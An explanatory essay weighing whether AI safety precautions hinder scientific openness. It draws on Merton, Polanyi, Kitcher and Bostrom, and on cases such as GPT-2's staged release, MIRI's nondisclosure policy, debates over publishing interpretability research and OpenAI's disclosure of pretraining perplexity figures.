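# Does AI safety research restrict the free exchange of ideas that scientific discovery needs?

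## Why discovery depends on open exchange, and how safety might limit it

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to find, explain or reduce harm from AI systems. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look inside them for the causes of bad behaviour and propose ways to prevent it. Alongside this research, companies and governments have taken precautions by holding back some results, filtering what models will answer and limiting who may use them. Critics say this concern for safety closes off results, tools and lines of thought that discovery depends on. Defenders say caution is compatible with open inquiry, and that safety research often requires more disclosure than science would otherwise get.

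Free exchange means researchers' ability to publish, read, check and build on one another's results, methods and tools. AI researchers have long valued it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the backlash against the closed-access journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the growing number of conferences that require authors to share code and data. They also found a conflict between openness and safety within the Montréal Declaration of 2018, a statement of principles for responsible AI. One principle holds that AI research should remain open to all, while another calls it prudent to restrict publication when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

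### Research, measures and hazards

A researcher who measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and publishes the figures is doing AI safety research. If the company behind the chatbot then programs it to refuse medical questions, that is a safety measure, meaning a rule or technical limit intended to reduce harm. People on both sides of the debate confuse the two, and researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. But the study gives other scientists figures they can read and check, so it is not open to the objection that the refusals take away answers they might have used.

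Much of the conflict between open exchange and safety comes from dual use, which means that the same work can be used for good or harm. For example, publishing a program that finds security flaws in software helps owners repair those flaws, but it also helps thieves exploit them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined a broader term, "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classes the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as a data hazard. An idea hazard requires no such detail. A capable developer may need only the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, or the news that somebody has made one. In an attention hazard, the facts are already public and the danger lies in pointing to them. These distinctions matter when weighing precautions, because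 a laboratory that withholds an idea deprives everyone who might have built on it, while withholding one data file deprives only a few specialists. The paper catalogues these harms but does not establish how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information.

### Why scientists share

Merton's classic essay *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) described four norms that scientists hold to be binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism" makes findings the common property of the scientific community and leaves the discoverer only recognition. Disinterestedness is a matter of institutional control. Scientists may have any private motives, but their colleagues punish them for serving those motives at the expense of the truth. Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgement on a belief until they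 have examined it by evidence and logic.

Merton called secrecy the antithesis of common ownership, the norm it most directly violates. His example was Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. Merton quoted Aldous Huxley's judgment that such a man, however gifted, is "selfish and anti-social". Scientists also have an incentive to follow the norm. If recognition is all that discoverers can own, and it comes only with publication, then ambition gives them a reason to publish.

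In Merton's account, publication also lets other scientists check results. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to scrutiny by fellow experts, and doubted that scientists were more honest than other people. If a result is kept secret, other scientists can't build on it or catch its errors. Merton inferred all this from what scientists wrote and what made them indignant, and sociologists later proposed counter-norms that work against openness. His essay is good evidence that scientists value openness, but much weaker evidence about how many discoveries openness produces.

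In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, asked what would happen if every scientist worked in complete isolation. Each would carry on for a while with problems drawn from what everyone already knew, but those problems would run out, no new ones of any value would replace them, and progress would stop. People shelling peas, by contrast, lose nothing by working apart. Polanyi concluded from this difference that scientists are cooperating even when nobody coordinates them.

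Polanyi compared scientists to a group of helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divide the pieces and work in separate rooms, hardly anything fits, because the neighbours of any given piece are mostly in other rooms. If each helper gets a full duplicate set, the team does little better than its best member would alone. The helpers need to work together at one table, in sight of one another, so that each piece one helper places shows the others a step that has just become possible. Nobody needs to know the finished picture. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment, and in science it happens through published results.

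Polanyi's jigsaw analogy explains well why exchange helps discovery, but it is of little use for estimating how much a restriction would slow it. Work in the analogy stops when the helpers are completely isolated from one another, and no safety measure comes near that. Withholding one piece delays only the helpers working along its edges, until they can make a replacement. The loss depends on how many other pieces would have joined to the missing one, and usually nobody knows that number.

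In Polanyi's republic of science, referees reject work that looks implausible given current knowledge, and he was willing to call this censorship. When Lord Rayleigh reported in 1947 that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave up astonishing amounts of energy, physicists could find no fault in the experiments but ignored them anyway. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing, and that science must risk ignoring a real discovery to keep out cranks. Free exchange in science has therefore always been filtered. A safety filter adds a new ground for rejection, since a reviewer may turn a paper away because it is right and it works, rather than because it is probably wrong.

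### Who should choose the problems

Polanyi was arguing against a movement to plan science for the public good, whose leading advocate in Britain was the physicist J. D. Bernal. In his essay *The Social Function of Science* (1938), which preceded his book of the same name, Bernal listed starvation, disease, slavery and war as evils that persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems. He argued that science could help remove them if it was conscious of its purpose, but would otherwise become a tool of other forces and lose the spirit of free inquiry. According to The New York Review of Books, Bernal assumed in the book that only a socialist government, within a centrally planned state, would choose to direct science in this way.

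Polanyi thought the aim impossible. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell for technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi reasoned that if he and Russell could not foresee this application forty years after Einstein published, no planner could have done so at the start. He also described an attempt after the war to have the Royal Society list neglected subjects for universities to take up. It produced seven recommendations and, as far as he could tell, had almost no effect. Polanyi claimed that planning brings research to a halt, but this episode shows only that one mild exercise in planning achieved little.

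The relativity story also has an implication he did not pursue. A safety committee in 1905 would have had no reason to stop Einstein, because not knowing where research will lead makes it as hard to steer away from harm as towards benefits.

Polanyi and Bernal disagreed over who should pick the problems scientists work on, but their views on secrecy were close. Merton's essay quotes Bernal's remark that modern science grew up with "a definite rejection of the ideal of secrecy", and Bernal's essay describes scientists as collaborating willingly, guided by advice and not by orders. This leaves two ways for a concern with safety to limit discovery: it can stop results from circulating, and it can steer researchers away from questions before there are any results. Merton's norm of common ownership concerns the first, and Polanyi's attack on central direction concerns the second. A critic who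 claims that safety does both needs separate evidence for each.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether some questions are better left alone. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, he imagines research revealing that some mixture of ordinary groceries, cooked together, would explode with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. He suggests that even people who think science should answer to no outside values may agree that a scientist ought to stop there. But they will add that the case is extreme and that the consequences of nearly all research are unpredictable.

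Kitcher's main argument concerns research into supposed natural differences between social groups, and it assumes two asymmetries. The political asymmetry is that a finding against a disadvantaged group would revive old prejudice and cost its members public support, while a finding in the group's favour would change almost nothing. The epistemic asymmetry is that the question is hard enough that a careful reader of the evidence would give the unfavourable hypothesis a probability of about 0.5, but most of society is biased enough to think the same evidence makes it nearly certain. If both hold, the group stands to lose from the research and has no real prospect of gaining. If it is also wrong to make the worst-off worse off, scientists should refrain from the research. Kitcher admits that proving the social effects in a real case would take a lot of sociological work.

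He nevertheless opposes a ban, because it would persuade people that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and the prejudice would grow. He doubts that withdrawing public funds would work better. He also expects little from scientists' own consciences, because those drawn to such questions will interpret the history differently. When there is doubt, he favors free inquiry. *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* offers a different remedy for bias, a scientific community whose members have diverse interests and background assumptions.

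For information hazards in AI, the example of the exploding groceries is a closer parallel than the argument about social groups. That argument concerns harm from error, where the public believes more than the evidence supports, while an information hazard does harm because the information is true. Kitcher's case against a ban also changes, because withholding a recipe for a weapon leaves no group under suspicion. Withholding it can still backfire, though. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is worth having.

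### The critics' argument as four claims

Put as strongly as possible, the case against safety runs as follows.

1. A concern for safety leads somebody to impose a restriction on research.
2. The restriction reduces exchange among researchers.
3. Because they exchange less, they discover less, or later.
4. The lost discovery is worth more than the harm that the restriction prevents.

Much of the argument rests on Polanyi's point about foresight. A review board can usually identify the harm it fears, but not the discovery its restriction will prevent, because nobody has made that discovery yet. A board that weighs only what it can identify will restrict too much, even if every member is honest and competent.

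To show that safety concerns caused a restriction, a critic needs more than an announcement that mentions safety. The record of the decision would help, as would a comparison with similar work that raised no safety concern. To show that exchange fell, the critic needs to compare what researchers shared with what they would have shared anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few AI laboratories always publish fully runnable systems, and that papers often lack the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication. A comparison with perfect openness would therefore overstate how much a precaution reduced exchange.

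The claim about discovery is harder to establish. A scientist whose request a model refuses has lost some exchange, but may soon reach the same result another way. One could settle this by comparing researchers who lost access to something with similar researchers who kept it, and following both groups long enough to see what each found. Other sciences, where restrictions have been imposed and later lifted, are a natural place to look for such comparisons.

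Weighing the loss against the harm requires estimating what would have happened without the restriction: how likely misuse was, how much damage it would have done, and how much of that risk the restriction removed. Whittlestone and Ovadya list doubts about efficacy among the main sources of disagreement, since another group may develop and release the same technology anyway. If a rival will publish the same thing in three months, the restriction prevents little harm, but it also delays science by only three months, so this common objection is weaker than critics suppose.

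People disagree about who has to prove what. Joshi argues in *The Censor's Burden* that a justified censor must meet a very high standard of evidence about the proposition in question, higher than the standard for knowledge. That standard applies most naturally to people who suppress a claim because they think it is false. Someone who withholds a dangerous recipe does not dispute that it is accurate, and instead needs to prove the prediction of harm. The critics also carry a burden, because their conclusion depends on all four claims. A person who is 80 per cent sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

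### Safety, commerce or the state

The claim that safety caused a restriction is often the weakest part of the argument, though it looks easy to establish. A company might refuse to release a model's weights, the learned parameters that would let anyone run and alter it, because outsiders could strip out its safeguards, because competitors could copy an expensive product, or because a government wants to keep the technology from a foreign army. The restriction is the same in each case, and the company has an incentive to give the most public-spirited explanation whatever its motive.

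None of these rival causes is new. Merton thought patents contradicted the common ownership of scientific knowledge, and he quoted an 1897 American court decision which held that an inventor may withhold his knowledge from the public. He also described how war divides scientists. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars signed a patriotic manifesto, and researchers on both sides were soon disparaging the enemy's science. The term "information hazard" can also cover commercial secrecy. Bostrom's catalogue of these hazards includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's secrets. By his definition, an executive could correctly call a publication an information hazard and mean only that it would help a competitor.

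A workable test is whether the restriction would exist without a safety motive. If it would, safety has not held science back in that case. If the company would have withheld the weights for one year anyway and safety concerns make it three, safety accounts for the two extra years. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the motive, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether the company also guards harmless results that are commercially valuable, how universities and non-profit groups handle comparable work, and whether the restriction ends when the safety concern does.

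The test gives an odd answer when safety and commercial motives are each enough to keep a model's weights private. The weights would stay private if either motive were removed, so the test implies that neither is responsible. This is less paradoxical in practice than it seems, because relaxing the safety rule alone would not make the weights available.

The test can miss a subtler effect. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. According to Merton, scientists who hoard results face their colleagues' disapproval. If talk of safety removes that disapproval, companies can keep secrets more easily and may keep more of them, even where no one involved is much concerned about safety. Critics have a fair point here, but to show that this happens, they would need to find companies becoming more secretive after safety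 became a respectable reason, and to rule out the simpler explanation that their secrets had become more valuable.

### The case for precaution

Defenders of precaution argue that there are options between publishing and suppressing. Whittlestone and Ovadya break a release down into its content, timing and distribution. A laboratory can publish a method but keep back the trained model, hold a result until others have built defences, or give some readers the full details before the rest. Computer security specialists commonly delay or coordinate the disclosure of a flaw so that defences can be built first. Other researchers still learn of the work, though some learn of it later or in less detail.

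Precaution may also protect openness. Polanyi held that scientists can keep their independence, and the "unhindered publicity" of their results, only while the public respects scientific authority. If a disaster were traced to a careless publication, scientists could lose that respect and face cruder controls from outside. This is plausible, but Polanyi asserted the link to public respect without measuring it, and people could also lose trust in scientists if they come to see safety as a cover for secrecy. Whittlestone and Ovadya propose established procedures for deciding what to release, so that the decision has some legitimacy and is not left to the laboratory that profits from it.

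The defenders' best point is that safety can require disclosure. Nobody can judge the risk of a system without knowing what it does, and a company that must justify its precautions has to reveal things it would otherwise keep private. Bostrom similarly argues that people committed to seeking the truth must examine how knowledge might do harm and report openly what they find. Where safety research works like this, it adds to exchange, so the critics' argument fails at the step where they claim that exchange falls.

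Kitcher answers the fear that a few bans will lead to many by keeping restrictions narrow: scientists should abstain only from inquiries whose consequences are clearly bad. That rule works for research on making explosives from groceries, but less well for a model that can write poems, prove theorems and plan a burglary. Whittlestone and Ovadya concede that much AI research develops very general capabilities, which makes the risks hard to assess before a project begins, though they think an early assessment could still identify some lines of work that are not worth pursuing.

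## Withholding results: when AI researchers decide not to publish

Most decisions to withhold AI research happen inside the laboratory that did the work. Google said in 2019 that it generally shares its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote this statement as one of the most notable public positions on the subject. Google's reviewers weigh the scale of the benefit against the downside, consider how unusual the work is, and look for ways to reduce the harm. The quoted passage leaves out who the reviewers are, how much risk is too much, and what a researcher can do if the reviewers decide against publication.

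### How a laboratory decides

The researchers who find a result are usually the first to judge whether it is hazardous. Some organisations have rules for what happens next. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published its internal policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy sorts projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while a defined group, such as everyone at the company, may know about a private one.

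OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives an unusually full list of the criteria the company considered when releasing a mid-sized version of GPT-2, a model that writes text. OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of the model, how much human help it needed, and how soon others would replicate it. The company also looked for signs of misuse, asked outside experts, and considered the demand for beneficial uses. It said it was still uncertain about some of these.

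An AI project typically produces a paper, code, training data and a model's weights, and a laboratory can withhold any of them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that each helps different people. A strong scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled groups, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford the computing needed to train a model. A laboratory that publishes the paper but withholds the weights may therefore stop a spammer but will do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

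There is no agreed length for a delay. One critic of OpenAI told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

Appeals are the least developed part of the process. An employee who disagrees with a refusal to publish can argue with managers or resign. Scientists elsewhere who might have used the result usually don't know it was withheld. Other fields have outside bodies for some of these decisions. Whittlestone and Ovadya mention organisations that classify microorganisms by risk and centres that handle information about critical software flaws.

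The decision becomes harder when several groups hold the same result. Suppose five laboratories each have a result that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging it and publishing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Laboratories could reduce it by consulting one another first, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes such conversations as difficult, because people had to talk candidly about proprietary systems and OpenAI often could not tell whom to approach.

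### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe model one part of the decision, which is whether publishing a result helps people who would misuse it more than people who would protect against misuse. They call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge, adapting a term from the study of war.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from one another, or to those who can't understand it or lack the equipment to use it. It most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply a result but could not have found it. In a hypothetical example, an amateur has a 5 per cent chance of being able to use a result and no chance of finding it alone, so publication raises the risk from that amateur by 5 percentage points. A state laboratory has a 95 per cent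 chance of being able to use the result but a 90 per cent chance of having it already, so publication adds only about 10 points. A competent criminal gang has a 60 per cent chance of being able to use it and a 10 per cent chance of having it already, so publication adds 54 points.

Who gains a new ability from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. Ready-made code for breaking into a computer helps even people with almost no skill. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, publishing it helps even skilled scientists outside that group.

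Defenders, too, gain from publication only if they lacked the knowledge and can apply it. People also have to start working on a solution, a good solution has to exist, and it has to be cheap enough to spread. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and computers install it over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. Publishing centrifuge designs for uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse still, because they would not have helped anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

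Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that no software update can change.

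Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should set aside the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what choice they would want "rolled out across the whole field". If every laboratory expects the others to publish, all of them will publish, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. This is good advice where one laboratory's restraint encourages restraint in others, but elsewhere a laboratory that follows it gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents almost no harm.

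The model covers security but leaves out the other benefits of publication, including economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge this, and accept that a result may be worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders. A critic can therefore agree with their analysis and still think laboratories withhold too much.

### What a delay is worth

Withholding a result delays its benefits as well as its harms. Suppose that a result, once public, would bring *b* units of benefit and *h* units of harm every month, and that if a laboratory withholds it, others will rediscover and publish it in *L* months. The laboratory then prevents *hL* units of harm and gives up *bL* units of benefit, for a net gain of (*h* − *b*)*L*.

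If publishing a result would bring 10 units of benefit and 6 of harm each month, withholding it until someone else rediscovers it three months later loses a net 12 units. If rediscovery takes thirty months, the loss is 120. A longer lead increases the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. On these assumptions, a delay is worthwhile only when the monthly harm exceeds the monthly benefit, or when somebody uses the time to build a defence.

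Suppose the laboratory warns defenders privately, and during the three-month delay they build a filter that cuts the harm from 6 units a month to 4. The filter saves 24 units over the year after publication, more than the 12 lost to the delay. The full saving counts only if nobody would otherwise have built the filter during that year. If defenders would have worked just as fast after publication, the delay gains nothing and still loses 12 units. A laboratory that delays without warning anyone also loses the 12 units, with no chance of this gain.

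Another assumption in the illustration is that everyone rediscovers the result at the same moment. Other responsible laboratories might instead find it in three months and keep it among themselves, while criminals would need six. Withholding would then prevent 36 units of harm and give up 30 of benefit, so it would be worthwhile even without a filter. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI may sometimes work this way, because the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own.

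In practice nobody knows *b*, *h* or *L*. The benefit is usually the hardest to estimate because, as Polanyi argued, nobody can foresee most of a discovery's uses.

### Openness and the race to build AI

Researchers might withhold results because of how openness affects competition between developers, as well as to prevent misuse. Bostrom is more concerned with competition in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers all have the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose making a very advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a week's lead would lose first place to a less careful developer by doing it. The same applies to safety measures that make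 a system slower or less capable.

This argument applies even to papers that no criminal could use. Publishing a cheaper way to train a model may reduce a cautious developer's lead, even if the method is harmless in itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding a paper for safety or for commercial reasons. The same is true when a developer refuses to release a model's weights.

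Bostrom does not recommend secrecy in general. He expects openness to do good in the near term, mostly by spreading useful techniques, and thinks it makes a monopoly over advanced AI less likely. He also sees a commercial reason for openness, since talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation. He describes openness about safety techniques as "unambiguously good", at least if it does not reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about how safe a system is than about how well it performs.

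He considers whether a laboratory could publish freely now and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Early results will have spread everywhere by then, so publishing them may not affect the final stage of the race. But a laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes can't make a believable promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

How much a delay matters depends partly on how much weight one gives to future generations. Bostrom notes that almost 1 per cent of the human population dies each year. Someone who gives priority to people now alive should therefore care about even modest delays to a technology that might save them, while someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe. Two people who agree on every fact about a withheld paper could still disagree about whether withholding it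 was worth the delay.

Bostrom's paper does not measure how openness affects the race, and he calls his conclusions tentative. Not everyone concerned with safety shared them. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described AI safety researchers as divided on openness and said many people feared leaving control of advanced AI to a few.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published a technical paper and a smaller version, 8 per cent of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It admitted that it was not sure this was right and that other groups could reproduce the work.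 It intended the delay to give researchers time to discuss the implications.

In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position and adopted what it called a staged release. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size version in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between versions gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

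OpenAI gave several research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University researchers found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from *The New York Times*, although a person had picked the better samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. The Cornell researchers also scored each version's credibility out of 10. The half-size model got 6.72 and the full one 6.91, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

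The delay was less useful for building defences. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the model's text. If it also classified 95 per cent of human writing correctly, and one post in every hundred came from a machine, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent, and it concluded in November that a detector would not be enough on its own.

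Meanwhile, other groups replicated GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Soon afterwards Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released the weights of a full-size copy they had built at Brown University (*OpenGPT-2*). They wanted to let others build on it and, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, to show that partial publication was futile. In terms of the earlier illustration, *L* was about six months. OpenAI withheld its own weights for roughly three more months, which can't have prevented much misuse. It said it was finishing the process to give the field a test case.

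OpenAI's restraint influenced some other laboratories. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release the large version, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. Researchers at the University of Washington initially withheld the large version of Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that people could study it. Others drew the opposite conclusion. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous, then later said they were dangerous and researchers therefore needed access to them.

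At the end of the nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", which critics could take as proof that the caution was unnecessary. OpenAI said it couldn't be aware of every threat, and it thought misuse would become more likely as text generators improved. The 2019 result is therefore weak evidence about whether a similar delay would be worthwhile for a more capable model.

The harm to science is also uncertain, though it looks modest. Researchers had the paper from the first day, and they used the smaller versions to study dialogue and complete computer code. By August the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2. Still, several teams spent time and computing power rebuilding a model that already existed. Groups without the money to do so had to wait, and nobody has counted the studies they would have done.

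Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested at the time that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The decision did bring OpenAI publicity, but the company later released the weights, which it would have had little reason to do if it were protecting a product. When it announced GPT-3 the next year, it sold access to the model without releasing the weights.

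### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, went much further. Its *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody deliberately decided to release them. MIRI was working on what it called deconfusion, which means learning to think clearly about problems that nobody yet knows how to state properly. It feared that real progress might help others build powerful AI before anyone could control it.

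MIRI also argued that secrecy would help its staff think. Researchers who expect to publish may avoid ideas that could be dangerous to share, but they can explore those ideas freely if they know the work will stay private. This reverses the usual objection to secrecy. It is plausible for the early stages of a project, when most scientists keep half-formed ideas to themselves, but less plausible after several years, when a group has had plenty of time to be misled by a mistaken idea its members share.

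MIRI had nothing to sell, so commercial motives explain very little here. This is about as clear a case as there is of a safety concern causing a restriction. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy applied to its research overall. The policy did not stop people from joining, since MIRI had added three research staff and thought it would most likely hire six to eight people by the end of 2019.

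In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI's two most senior researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it the organisation's main effort.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in a 2021 account that the organisation told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could put them in touch with colleagues doing similar work. Taylor was describing the period before MIRI announced its policy, and other people connected with MIRI disputed parts of her account. If she is right about this practice, some MIRI researchers were like people working on Polanyi's jigsaw in separate rooms, and they relied on one executive to know which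 pieces might fit together.

The evidence doesn't show that secrecy ruined MIRI's research. The problem was extremely hard, and researchers who published everything did not solve it in those years either. MIRI also changed its topics, methods and staff at about the same time as its disclosure policy, so nobody can separate the effects. It continued to publish some theoretical work, including Scott Garrabrant's research on how to reason about agents that are part of the world they act in. That work offers only a rough comparison, because the public and private projects dealt with different questions.

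When an open research programme fails, other scientists can see what it tried and where it went wrong, and sometimes they salvage part of it. Because MIRI kept its research secret, its critics could not examine the failed work this way, and its supporters could not show that any of it was valuable.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour before it appears. Bostrom's advice would be to share such safety research, except for techniques that reveal too much other information. Interpretability might fall under that exception, because a better understanding of how models work might also help people build stronger ones.

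In at least one case, a study meant to explain AI models helped other researchers improve them. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Later that year a group of computer scientists used a test based on induction heads to find out why an alternative to the standard type of language model performed worse. They then designed a new model, H3, that nearly matched the standard type.

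Soares supported interpretability research but argued in 2023 that it could become dangerous if it went well, and that researchers might at some point have to stop publishing it. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan responded to such concerns the same year in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They found no general answer and advised researchers to compare how much a result helps people control AI with how much it helps them build it. They proposed publishing most low-risk work widely and showing riskier results to a few trusted people first.

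H3 shows that the risk is real, but not that it is large. Its designers might have devised the same test on their own, and engineers have many other sources of ideas. Secrecy would also be particularly harmful in this field, because interpretability researchers can easily see patterns in a model that turn out to mean nothing, and they depend on other people to test their explanations. If a laboratory relied on a private method to certify a model as safe, an error in the method could be more dangerous than a leak.

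### Secrecy at the large companies

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that time. By the test in the previous section, safety did not cause most of the secrecy, because OpenAI would have kept the details from its competitors anyway.

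OpenAI had predicted such a change in its 2018 Charter, which said that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The GPT-4 report partly fits that prediction, because OpenAI published a long account of the model's risks alongside it. But in 2018 OpenAI had no product comparable to ChatGPT, which it launched in late 2022. Its secrets became far more valuable while safety was becoming a more accepted reason for keeping them, so the timing can't show which change had the greater effect.

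A company can evidently become more secretive without citing safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made its review of papers stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The researchers said the reason was commercial. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design on which nearly all chatbots depend.

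Some of the researchers also said DeepMind had blocked papers for reputational reasons, including one that revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company suppresses work on security flaws. If the researchers are right, commercial secrecy held back safety research, which is the opposite of the critics' complaint.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and in the list of companies may explain part of the fall. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Safety is a poor explanation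 for much of this, because information such as the number of people using a chatbot seems unlikely to help a criminal, though it could help a competitor or a plaintiff.

### Publishing a trade secret for safety

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed internal measurements of how well the company's models had learned during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. AI companies usually treat such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

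The measure is log-perplexity. Testers give a model text it did not see in training and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, so a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that at this point it began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model's to a choice among about 2.1.

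Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and pass each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

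The attribution test applies to disclosure as well as secrecy. Publishing the figures has a commercial cost, so concern for safety is a reasonable explanation for it. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and set the standard for everyone else, but the figures are public whatever its motives.

The scores have limited scientific value, however. OpenAI measured them on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and they do not show how the company improved its models. Bostrom calls this kind of disclosure openness about capabilities, and distinguishes it from openness about science. He thought it would help society prepare but might also intensify the race, since a competitor that learns it is behind may decide to hurry.

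The measure also misses a lot. Pachocki admits that it does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered hardly any of that progress. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Google DeepMind researchers doubt that a low score proves accuracy, and that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a date.

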